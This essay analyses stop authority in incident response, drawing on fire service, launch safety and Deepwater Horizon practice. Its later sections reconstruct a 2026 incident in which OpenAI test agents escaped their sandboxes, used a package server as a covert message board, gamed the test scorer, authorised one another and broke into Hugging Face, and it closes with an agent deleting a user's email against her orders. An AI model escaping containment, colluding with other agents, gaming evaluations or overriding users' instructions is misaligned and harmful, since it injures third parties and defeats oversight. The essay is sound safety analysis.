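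### Where the 40% figure comes from

Microsoft recommends full automation because customers using it had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than customers at lower automation levels, according to data from "the past year". The claim appeared as early as 17 January 2021 in *Automation defaults are changing* (2021), a post by the user israelcohen on Microsoft's Defender blog, so "the past year" meant roughly 2020. The post announced that customers who had opted in to preview features would move from approval to full automation. Everywan found the same figure, with the same wording, in Microsoft's documentation on 31 August 2026.

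Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer comparison, but it has removed more of the waiting for approval. In September 2026 it integrated automated investigation on computers into its antivirus software. Detection and response run automatically there, according to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026). For email, Microsoft's *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Similarity Clusters in AIR* describes an update that can automatically approve all the actions an investigation would otherwise have left pending.

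The 2021 post doesn't give the number of customers or the method, and it reports no adjustment for how much malware each group encountered. If both groups had encountered the same amount and full automation had removed all of it, the other customers would have left about 29% in place. But the groups may have differed from the start. New customers had received full automation by default since August 2020, and their machines may have held old infections that Defender was finding for the first time. Customers who kept manual approval may have had other security products that caught malware earlier.

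A count of removals is also a poor measure of delay, because a file that an analyst approves for removal on the sixth day counts the same as one the software removes in a minute. Delay could raise the count at the lower automation levels if malware spreads during the wait and leaves more copies to remove. So if approval did cause the 40% gap, the most likely reason is that many requests were never approved. israelcohen mentions "thousands of cases" in which customers with full automation contained threats while others remained at high risk because of long waits, but gives no waiting times.

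Microsoft did not report how many harmless files either group removed, and preventing such removals is the reviewer's job. The comparison also concerns high-confidence malware, which is the easiest material to judge. Automatic defences can do serious damage when they are wrong. In a 2026 experiment reported by longform.social, a researcher tricked another automatic Defender feature into disabling all 18 accounts in a domain, including the administrator's.

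Still, Microsoft had a reasonable case for changing the default, based less on the 40% than on the other improvements in the post. Detection had become more accurate, and customers could now undo an action on one machine or across the whole organisation. Undoing a quarantine returns the file, although it doesn't make up for the time someone spent without it. Microsoft has also made a stronger measure reversible, cutting a compromised machine off from the network. Devicebase's *Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026) describes a preview version that isolates the machine for a limited time and lets staff release it at any point.

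### An illustration: when a wait pays for itself

Neither DORA nor Microsoft has published the figures needed to compare the cost of waiting with the harm reviewers prevent, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the online shop has 1,000 incidents a year and its agent proposes one repair for each. Of these repairs, 950 are reversible, such as a restart, and 50 are irreversible, such as deleting a volume. One in a hundred of each kind is wrong. A wrong reversible repair costs $5,000 to fix, and a wrong irreversible one costs $2 million. Approval takes five minutes and the fault costs $200 a minute in the meantime, so each wait costs $1,000 whether or not the repair is right.

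For a single repair, approval is worthwhile if

chance the repair is wrong × share of wrong repairs the reviewer catches × harm from a wrong repair > cost of the wait.

The expected harm from a reversible repair is only $50, so even a perfect reviewer could not justify a wait that costs $1,000. The expected harm from an irreversible repair is $20,000, as in the earlier example, so a reviewer needs to catch only 5% of the wrong repairs to justify the same wait. The table gives yearly totals for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong repairs, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, and for one who catches half.

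| Repairs that wait for approval | Cost of waiting | Harm avoided at a 13.6% catch rate | Harm avoided at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $142,000 | $524,000 |
| 950 reversible | $950,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| 50 irreversible | $50,000 | $136,000 | $500,000 |

Reviewing every repair loses money even if the reviewer catches half the mistakes, because almost all the cost comes from waits that prevent very little harm. Reviewing only the irreversible repairs saves money even if the reviewer catches just 13.6% of mistakes. The break-even point falls between the two kinds of repair, at a harm of $200,000 per mistake if the reviewer catches half and about $735,000 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. A better reviewer therefore justifies holding more kinds of action for approval.

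The agent's true error rate may be higher than one in a hundred. Security Point Break (2026) reports that another Microsoft product, an AI agent that looks for threats other tools missed, was correct in 80.1% of 1,088 graded alerts. A false alert may not lead to a wrong repair, since someone may dismiss it before acting. But if a fifth of the shop's reversible repairs were wrong, the errors would do $950,000 of harm a year, and having a perfect reviewer check the reversible repairs would only break even.

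The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages and the cost of refusing sound repairs, which both count against requiring approval. It also treats a $2 million loss as 400 times as bad as a $5,000 one, but a small company that could not survive the larger loss should pay more than the expected value to avoid it. Finally, the calculation assumes a steady cost per minute, which does not fit a spreading intrusion.

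In this example, the shop would make a wrong irreversible repair about once every two years without review. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would prevent one about every 15 years, while the waits would cost $50,000 a year. Managers looking back over a typical year would see 50 delays and probably no wrong repair prevented, even though the review was worth having. A one-year survey or a count of malware removed would probably miss the benefit for the same reason.

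The shop can also reduce the harm caused by waiting. If attaching a spare disk would let customers order again, the agent can do that immediately and wait to delete "orders-old" until someone has asked the accounts department. Another hour in the approval queue then does almost no harm.

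## The safety officer: stopping work that someone else commands

An approval queue controls one action at a time. If an agent keeps proposing dangerous repairs, someone must be able to stop it altogether, even if the person running the response objects. American emergency services give a safety officer the power to stop work that someone else commands. Software companies' published guides leave out this role.

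### The Incident Command System

Firefighters created the Incident Command System to coordinate the many agencies that fight wildfires in Southern California. *Incident Command for IT* (Chapman, 2018) dates it to the 1970s, Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander* to 1974, and Google to 1968. Chapman says nearly all US public safety agencies now use it, often because state or federal funding depends on it.

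Under the system, every responder reports to one boss, and the chain of command leads up to the incident commander. The commander fills every role until somebody else takes it. In a large incident, separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance, and three officers assist the commander directly. One deals with the press and the public, one with other organisations, and one with safety.

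FEMA, quoting the national doctrine for managing incidents, says the safety officer monitors operations, writes the safety plan and advises the commander on responders' health and safety. The officer also "stops and/or prevents unsafe acts during the incident". But "ultimate responsibility for the safe conduct of incident management" remains with the commander and with supervisors at every level. A safety officer can therefore order a crew out of a burning building, but the commander is still responsible for the crew's safety. FEMA's wording leaves open whether the commander may then send the crew back in.

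EMSI's *Ask an Expert*, a column by emergency management consultants, argues that the power to stop work belongs to the commander, who delegates it to the safety officer. It advises safety officers to ask about the limits of that power when they are briefed. In practice, an officer usually stops one task rather than the whole response. Except in extreme danger, the officer first talks to the task's supervisor and looks for a safer way to do it. Most commanders want to hear about a stop immediately.

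US workplace safety law gives the safety officer more power in emergencies involving hazardous materials. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, the commander must appoint a safety official. That official can override the commander and alter, suspend or end the operation if conditions threaten responders' lives or pose an imminent danger.

Fire services also rely on people who hold no special post. FCABC's *Incident Safety Officer (ISO)* (2024), a guideline from a fire chiefs' association, gives any firefighter who sees an unsafe act both the authority and the duty to intervene. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Incident Commanders* leaves the decision with the commander, but lets anyone raise a safety concern without penalty and obliges the commander to deal with it promptly.

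### What software teams kept and what they left out

Increment counts 36 named roles in the full system, but software companies use only a few. Google's earlier chapter retells the story of Mary, the overloaded engineer, with those roles in place. Mary asks her colleague Sabrina to take command and continues the repair. Sabrina tells the engineers who join to put Mary's tasks first and to keep Mary informed of anything else they do, and nobody makes a change like Malcolm's without telling Mary.

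PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers to outages, separates command from repair completely. In PagerDuty's *Different Roles*, the commander delegates every repair to an expert on the affected service. PagerDuty's *Incident Commander* makes the commander the highest-ranking person on the call, whatever that person's normal job. If an executive joins and orders everyone to stop, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" An executive who says yes becomes the commander, and otherwise has to stop interrupting or leave the call.

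PagerDuty's list of roles, like Google's, has no safety officer. The nearest equivalent is the deputy, who alerts the commander to overlooked problems. But the deputy is also the commander's assistant and stand-in, and has no power to stop a repair. Before acting on a plan, the commander asks whether anyone has strong objections, listens, and makes the final decision. Chapman, who created Google's incident management system, similarly advises responders: "Even if you disagree, support the decision".

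Software companies sometimes put someone above the commander. Great Circle Associates' *Area Command* (2026), from Chapman's consulting firm, describes how Slack handled simultaneous incidents that each needed exclusive use of the company's release system for a risky fix. A temporary "area commander" decided which fix went first. This happened about twice a year and usually lasted an hour. The area commander could make a team wait, but did so to settle priorities, not because a repair looked dangerous.

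Software companies had good reason to leave out the safety officer when they adapted the system, because FEMA's officer protects responders from injury and engineers at their desks seldom need that. But an agent that deletes the wrong volume harms customers and colleagues who may not know that an incident is under way. Giving someone authority to protect them would extend the safety officer's job beyond FEMA's description, which covers neither data nor customers.

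### A separate authority for rockets

At the Eastern Range in Florida, Air Force and Space Force staff have traditionally held the power to stop a launch company's flight. They have stood ready to destroy a rocket by remote command if it left its course and endangered the public, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. The staff decide whether the danger justifies destroying the rocket, even though the launch company bears the loss.

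These officers have the technical means to stop a flight as well as the right. FAA launch rules, as they stood in February 2026, required a control system that sends the destruct signal when a flight safety official triggers it, and defined that system to include the switches and all the linking equipment. The officers also have good information. A National Academies study of the launch ranges cites a requirement for at least two independent sources of tracking data throughout powered flight, so a fault in one need not mislead the officer.

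The safety organisation also settles disputes about its requirements. Under NASA's (2023) rules for its Wallops launch site, a programme can ask to adapt a safety requirement to its own rocket. If a safety authority refuses and the two sides cannot agree, the programme takes its case to the next level of the safety authority, and so on until someone resolves it. The programme's own managers cannot use their rank to overrule the safety staff. This procedure concerns requirements, which leave time for argument, unlike an order to destroy a rocket in flight.

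Even a well-equipped officer can be too slow. The National Academies study found that the destruct equipment almost never failed completely, but that the command was often unnecessary because the rocket exploded or broke up before the officer could react. Launch companies are now adopting systems that end an errant flight automatically, which also means the Space Force needs about a dozen fewer facilities per launch. Someone must still set the limits for a safe flight before launch, and a separate authority has a say only if the company needs its consent to those limits.

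### Who can reverse a stop

| Who holds the stop power | Who can overrule a stop | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The incident commander, as at PagerDuty | Whoever formally takes over command | The commander |
| A safety officer inside the command | Usually the commander, but not in a hazardous-materials emergency while the danger is imminent | Probably the commander, who delegated the power |
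| Separate range safety staff | Nobody in the launch company | Nobody, once the rocket is destroyed |

In all these arrangements, restarting receives much less attention than stopping, partly because a fire crew can see whether a roof has collapsed and a destroyed rocket cannot resume its flight. But a software team can restart almost anything, and may do so before it understands what went wrong.

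Google's *Incident Response* describes a case from 2017. Jasper, a developer on call for the Google Home smart speaker, noticed that a new software version was fetching voice-recognition files far too often. He stopped the release on 22 May, when it had reached 25% of users. A colleague linked the problem to a known bug, the team had the servers' request limit raised temporarily, and the release resumed. The bug turned out to explain only part of the traffic. Customers began reporting errors on 31 May, when the release had reached half of users, and raising the limit again seemed to fix them. The release reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, when few developers were at work, and half of users' requests failed that weekend.

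Jasper's stop was early and correct, and he didn't need a special officer to make it. The team lost the benefit of the stop by accepting a plausible explanation that nobody had confirmed. Google concluded that the team should have postponed the release until it knew the cause. Nobody had declared an incident, so no commander was responsible for asking whether the explanation was good enough.

### The case for separating the two jobs

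An incident commander has reasons to keep going that a safety officer does not. PagerDuty says the commander's purpose is to "keep the incident moving towards resolution", and teaches that a wrong decision is better than no decision. That is sound advice for choosing between two restarts, since the team can try the second if the first fails, but poor advice when one option is deleting a volume, because the team may be unable to recover from a wrong deletion.

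The commander has usually chosen the current plan and defended it to executives, so calling it off means admitting to them that the last half hour was wasted. A safety officer who had no part in the plan can call it dangerous without admitting a mistake. FEMA's arrangement makes the officer only partly independent, because the officer reports to the commander and may hesitate to contradict them. A small incident may have no separate safety officer. Under FCABC's guideline, the commander is the safety officer until somebody else takes the job.

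### The case against it

Divided authority can leave responders with two sets of orders. PagerDuty warns that an executive who overrides the commander can cripple a response. Its guidance is to ask whether the executive wants to take command, which forces them to accept responsibility along with the power. A safety officer who can only stop work never has to restore service, and so has less reason to consider the harm that stopping could do.

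The officer may also know less than the commander. EMSI points out that the commander may already have been briefed on a risk and accepted it because the alternative was worse. The consultants would not want a safety specialist without emergency experience in the role, because that person may not accept the risks that are unavoidable in any response.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, describes a dispute at NASA over who could abort an Apollo launch in the first ten seconds of flight, before the rocket cleared its tower. Officials at the launch site thought their launch operations director was best placed to order an abort. The astronauts, who had the most to lose from either a needless abort or a late one, objected that the director might order it at a bad moment. Halting an AI agent halfway through moving a database carries a milder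 version of this risk, because the half-moved data may be harder to use than either the old copy or the new one.

Delay is a weaker objection to a safety officer than to an approval gate. A gate makes every held action wait, sound or not, while a safety officer causes no delay until the officer intervenes. Organisations can also agree in advance on steps that need no discussion. *Incident Roles*, from the software-hosting company GitLab, always allows engineers responding to an outage to return recently changed feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) to their previous state without asking permission. Pausing an agent before its next action could work the same way, if the pause does not leave a change half finished.

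### Deepwater Horizon and the unused right to stop

The case for separation assumes that people who have the power to stop work will use it. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, workers had that power but did not use it in time to prevent a blowout. Transocean's rig was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which Halliburton had cemented. The blowout and fire killed 11 people, and the well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil.

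The crew was closing the well temporarily, which involved replacing the heavy drilling mud inside it with seawater. The mud's weight helped hold back the oil and gas, so without it the crew would depend on the cement. A negative pressure test checks the cement by lowering the pressure in the well and watching for a leak. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that the work went ahead even though several such tests had failed to show that the cement was sound. Oil and gas began to flow when seawater replaced the mud.

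BP, Transocean and Halliburton all had "stop work" programmes. The official investigators found no evidence that the rig crew knew of the multiple anomalies, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*. A worker who sees one odd reading may reasonably assume that somebody else understands it, so the right to stop the job is of little use to people who don't know there are others.

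Part of the failure looks like poor judgement rather than missing information, because somebody knew the results of the pressure tests and went on regardless. The official report, as PBS described it, also blamed poor communication and an "overall complacency" aboard the rig. Transocean, which had a stake in the findings, could not explain why the crew had not noticed the abnormal pressure sooner, according to OE Digital's *Transocean's Macondo report pins blame on BP*.

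The investigators also reported that on the day of the blowout, a BP contractor proposed an extra run to clean the well before a measurement. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, replied that "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed". This was a proposal for extra work rather than a stop, and nothing suggests that the run would have prevented the blowout. But Guide's complaint applies to almost every successful stop. If the accident never happens, people see only the cost of the stop, and someone whose performance is judged on cost will remember it.

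Deepwater Horizon therefore supports part of each case. Giving everyone the right to stop work was not enough, which favours making it somebody's job to collect the warning signs and act on them. But an officer outside the command would have needed the test results and the skill to interpret them, and might have been as complacent as everyone else. The accident cannot show whether a separate officer would have done better, or how often workers elsewhere use the same right successfully, because when a stop prevents an accident there is usually no investigation to record it.

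### Who should stop the deletion of "orders-old"

At the online shop, the engineer who set the agent to work leads the repair, and a colleague commands the response. Both want customers to be able to order again, so a third person should watch for irreversible actions and have the authority to stop one even if the commander objects. At three in the morning, this could be whoever is on call for another team. That person needs to see the storage system's records as well as the agent's account of its actions, for the same reason that range officers have two sources of tracking data.

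The safety officer's power to overrule the commander should be narrow, as it is in the hazardous-materials rule. On the earlier figures, a ten-minute stop costs $10,000 and a wrong deletion costs $2 million. If ten minutes is enough to find out whether anyone needs the volume, the stop is worthwhile when the chance that someone does is above 0.5%, and the agent put that chance at 1%. A wrong restart adds one minute to the outage, which costs $1,000, so stopping a restart for ten minutes would lose money even if the officer were certain it was wrong. The commander should therefore decide disagreements about restarts.

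The officer can halt only the deletion and let the agent go on reading logs or attach a spare disk. The officer should tell the commander at once, because the commander may know something that settles the matter, such as that the accounts department has already copied its archive elsewhere. Checking that would take a minute or two, so an officer who stopped the deletion without knowing about the copy would cause only a short delay.

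All this depends on the officer hearing about the deletion before it runs. Crane had no such warning at PocketOS. The agent, or the software around it, has to announce an irreversible action and delay it long enough for someone to object.

The officer should allow the deletion to resume only when a condition agreed at the start of the stop is met. Either the accounts department confirms that it does not need the volume, or an engineer copies the volume and checks that the copy can be restored. A new explanation from the agent of why the volume is obsolete should not be enough. The Google Home team resumed its release after an explanation of that kind from a person who knew the system.

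## OpenAI and Hugging Face: who could stop the evaluation runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents escaping their restrictions more than six weeks earlier. They saw more signs in late June and early July, but each time the work continued or soon resumed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards it uses for customers. It relied on sandboxes with no direct internet access to contain the agents. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a shared internal service that supplies software packages. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports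 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported the agents' main aim, which METR and another research firm, Redwood Research, had worked out from transcripts. The agents had found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems, and they were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

### Late May: a team sees the message board

The trouble began while OpenAI was training several research models in May and June by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Some tasks were impossible because they needed files from the internet, which the agents were not supposed to reach. On 12 May, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the agents came to use Artifactory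 as a message board. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software.

By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Training continued, and the report does not name the team or say whom it told or whether it could stop a training run.

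Training changes the model, so letting a training run continue can do lasting harm. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as training went on. The company thinks training reinforced this behaviour and probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to the agents in July. A halt in late May might have prevented some of this learning, but by July deleting the message board could not undo it.

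### 27 June: staff trace an alert and let the run continue

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program probes machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

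OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The test itself may have been part of the reason, because agents told to break into software can set off intrusion alarms even when they behave as intended. But Artifactory was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not a target in the test. The staff may also have underestimated how much access the agents had gained. They probably did not know in June that the agents had administrator access, because the technical report first describes responders finding an unauthorised Artifactory user on 5 July.

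The word "advised" leaves it unclear who made the decision. The on-call staff may have had the power to stop the run and chosen not to, or they may have been advising the researchers who had started the run and wanted its results. Either way, the run could continue without anyone's permission. Two days later, agents were running their own commands on Artifactory.

Pausing the test would have delayed the researchers and left computers idle, but it would not have kept customers waiting, and the researchers could have run the test again. Even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause long enough to examine Artifactory, where responders might have discovered the agents' administrator access eight days sooner.

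### 5 to 7 July: a halt that lasted two days

The first interruption was accidental and came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. An alert on 5 July led responders to examine it, and this time they found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. These responders evidently had the authority to shut down a shared service.

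The rebuilt Artifactory came online about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, removed the shared login from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. On 6 July, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet the on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This information should have raised doubts about a restart, but it had not reached the people in charge of the response. The technical report does not say who approved the restart or what they had to establish first.

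OpenAI's repairs were not enough for agents that had learned to look for flaws, because those agents could look for another one, though the repairs would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the later break-in "primarily as a security issue". The company has since concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

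On 6 July, the new restrictions blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But within about a day of the restart on 7 July, an agent reached the internet through Artifactory by another route. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board, using folder names as messages. As with the Google Home release in 2017, the halt was justified, but the team restarted without fully understanding the problem. A trial restart with a few closely watched agents might have shown that they were still trying to get out.

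### 8 to 20 July: the break-in and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and login details that other people had left exposed online to take control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data and code. Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening, so nobody there decided to let it continue. The company had monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these evaluations.

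The closest thing to an approval was a message from another agent. According to OpenAI, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the others.

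Hugging Face had the strongest interest in stopping the agents, but it could defend only its own systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. ExploitGym runs continued at OpenAI for another two days.

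On 19 July, agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems, and a security monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took full control of a machine outside their sandbox and used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. These secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

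Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs and publicly disclosed its own role on 21 July.

Stopping the research model itself took longer. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another saved version from the same family still in light use and shut it down. Someone with full authority to stop a model also needs a complete list of where it is running.

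### What OpenAI changed in August, and what followed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as OpenAI's first pause of development work over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and its policy required a pause at that level.

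The post also introduced a rule for stopping research. A monitoring system checks agents' actions and reasoning, and its most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, because staff must now justify letting a run continue. When OpenAI announced the rule, it required monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

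The 30 minutes begin when staff receive the page. OpenAI aims to send that page within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the activity, so an agent could run for an hour after detection even if everyone met the targets. The agents moved faster than that on 11 July, when production credentials appeared on their message board 26 minutes after their first confirmed theft of secrets from a Hugging Face machine.

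The rule also depends on staff responding when they are paged. In August, OpenAI was still working on software to end an evaluation if staff did not respond within a short time. It was also developing tools that would let responders halt runs across the company by type of work, agent or test. It promised to define who may pause or end activity and who approves restarting it.

By November, OpenAI had built some of this. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks research work and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, adds that the monitors can pause a task directly when the risk is high enough. OpenAI published a wider account of its safeguards on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, if a research model reaches the internet,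 work now pauses automatically without waiting for anyone to answer a page.

| Change | Status in August 2026 | Progress by 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | In force | Monitors cover all internal uses of models with tools |
| Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation of staff | Automatic pause if a research model reaches the internet |
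| End an evaluation when nobody answers | In development | The automatic pause covers internet access; EconoTimes mentions no general version |
| Halt runs by type of work, agent or test | In development | Control Room can stop research jobs within 35 seconds |
| Define who may stop activity and who approves a restart | Promised | EconoTimes mentions no such rules |

In late May, OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access, but the training continued. In September, the company's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the gap, EconoTimes reports. The pause is better evidence of change than a written rule, because OpenAI accepted an 11-day delay to its most important research. EconoTimes does not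 say who ordered the pause, how soon after the discovery it began, or who approved the restart.

### Would earlier detection have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timeline makes this plausible. The first confirmed theft from Hugging Face's systems happened at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 76 hours after the agents regained internet access and about 60 hours after they rebuilt their message board. A monitor that detected either event could have given more than two days' warning.

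On 9 July, about 44 hours before the theft from Hugging Face, agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The latest warning consistent with OpenAI's claim would have come too late to prevent this intrusion. OpenAI does not give the hour its monitors would have paged staff, so its claim does not establish whether staff could have prevented it.

The claim also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI adjusted its monitors during the investigation to catch more of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitors should therefore do well on recordings of that incident, but may do less well on an attack that looks different. They detected the September breach, which is some evidence that they work on new cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and audits of current traffic among the company's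 tests of its monitoring.

A useful test would also count false alarms. Under the 30-minute rule, staff have to prove that an alert is false, which is harder at three in the morning after several harmless pages. If false alarms are common, approval fatigue could set in with these pages as it does with permission prompts. OpenAI's Auto-review works without anyone answering a page. In preliminary experiments on recordings from the incident, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

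But the alert of 27 June reached people at OpenAI two weeks before the break-in, and they correctly identified which evaluation had caused the alert and how the agents were communicating. Better detection might have shown them how much access the agents had, but it would not have shown whether they had to stop the run.

The 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts. If it had applied on 27 June and the alert had been graded that severe, it would have required a pause. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, not a false alert, and judged that it did not justify stopping the run. The rule does not accept that judgment as a reason to continue. But a port sweep during a hacking test might have received a lower grade, and the run could then have continued.

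The rule also covers fewer situations than those that led to it. It is part of the system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a separate security tool. In late May, a team noticed the behaviour on its own. The decision on 7 July was about restarting, and the rule sets no conditions for that. OpenAI's planned escalation rules are meant to cover security alerts and employees' observations as well, so they may matter more than the 30-minute limit.

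On 19 July, such a rule could have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the 956 secrets, if OpenAI had paged staff at 12:03 and they had paused the runs at 12:33. That pause would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents had taken its data six days earlier.

### Admissions and outside criticism

OpenAI published its technical report and a summary on the same day, but only the summary admits that people should have acted differently with the information they had. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary says they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

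Jake Williams, an outside security specialist, was harsher. Quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he said that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to detect further exploits, which he called "nothing short of negligence". His criticism fits the restart of 7 July better than the events of late June. By 7 July responders had found that agents controlled Artifactory, and the company still resumed the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. In late June, monitoring did produce an alert, and people chose not to stop the run. IANS also recommends that companies decide in advance which unexpected behaviour counts as an incident, which the on-call staff would have needed on 27 June. It further recommends investigating before restoring an agent's access,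 which applies to whoever approved the July restart.

Outsiders still have little evidence about why staff made these decisions. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the observations in May, the advice of 27 June, the halt on 5 July and the five and a half hours on 19 July. The independent review therefore provides much information about how the agents cooperated, but OpenAI is the only public source for most of the decisions to stop or continue.

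In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Legal action may reveal more about who decided what. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes.

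### Whether a stop can survive an objection

The technical report says that staff who receive a page "have the option to end the relevant experiments". This gives them the power to stop a run, but the report does not establish that this power is independent. OpenAI pages the research teams, among others. These teams are often best placed to recognise a false alarm because they know what agents are supposed to do in the test, but they also lose the most time and results if the run stops.

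Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group can only recommend under the framework, whereas FEMA's safety officer can stop an unsafe act. The board committee is more independent, but it is too slow for a decision that staff must make in half an hour.

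EconoTimes reports that OpenAI refers disputes over whether to disclose a safety incident to its Safety Advisory Group. The August report does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether to stop an evaluation run.

If a research lead is sure that an alert is harmless and a security engineer is not, the rule favours the engineer after 30 minutes, because the lead's confidence is not conclusive evidence. But OpenAI gives the instruction to the teams jointly and does not say whether the engineer may pause the run alone, whether a research executive may reverse the pause, or whether anyone outside the research teams must agree before the run restarts.

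## Making a stop take effect on a running agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had undisputed authority to stop her own AI agent but couldn't do it for a few minutes. She had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email. It started deleting messages and continued while she typed orders to stop into her phone.

### Summer Yue's inbox

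Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini desktop computer, according to Gizmodo. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, citing TechCrunch, reports that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. She then asked it what it would archive or delete in her real inbox. In a post that Willison reproduced, she says she also told it "don't action until I tell you to."

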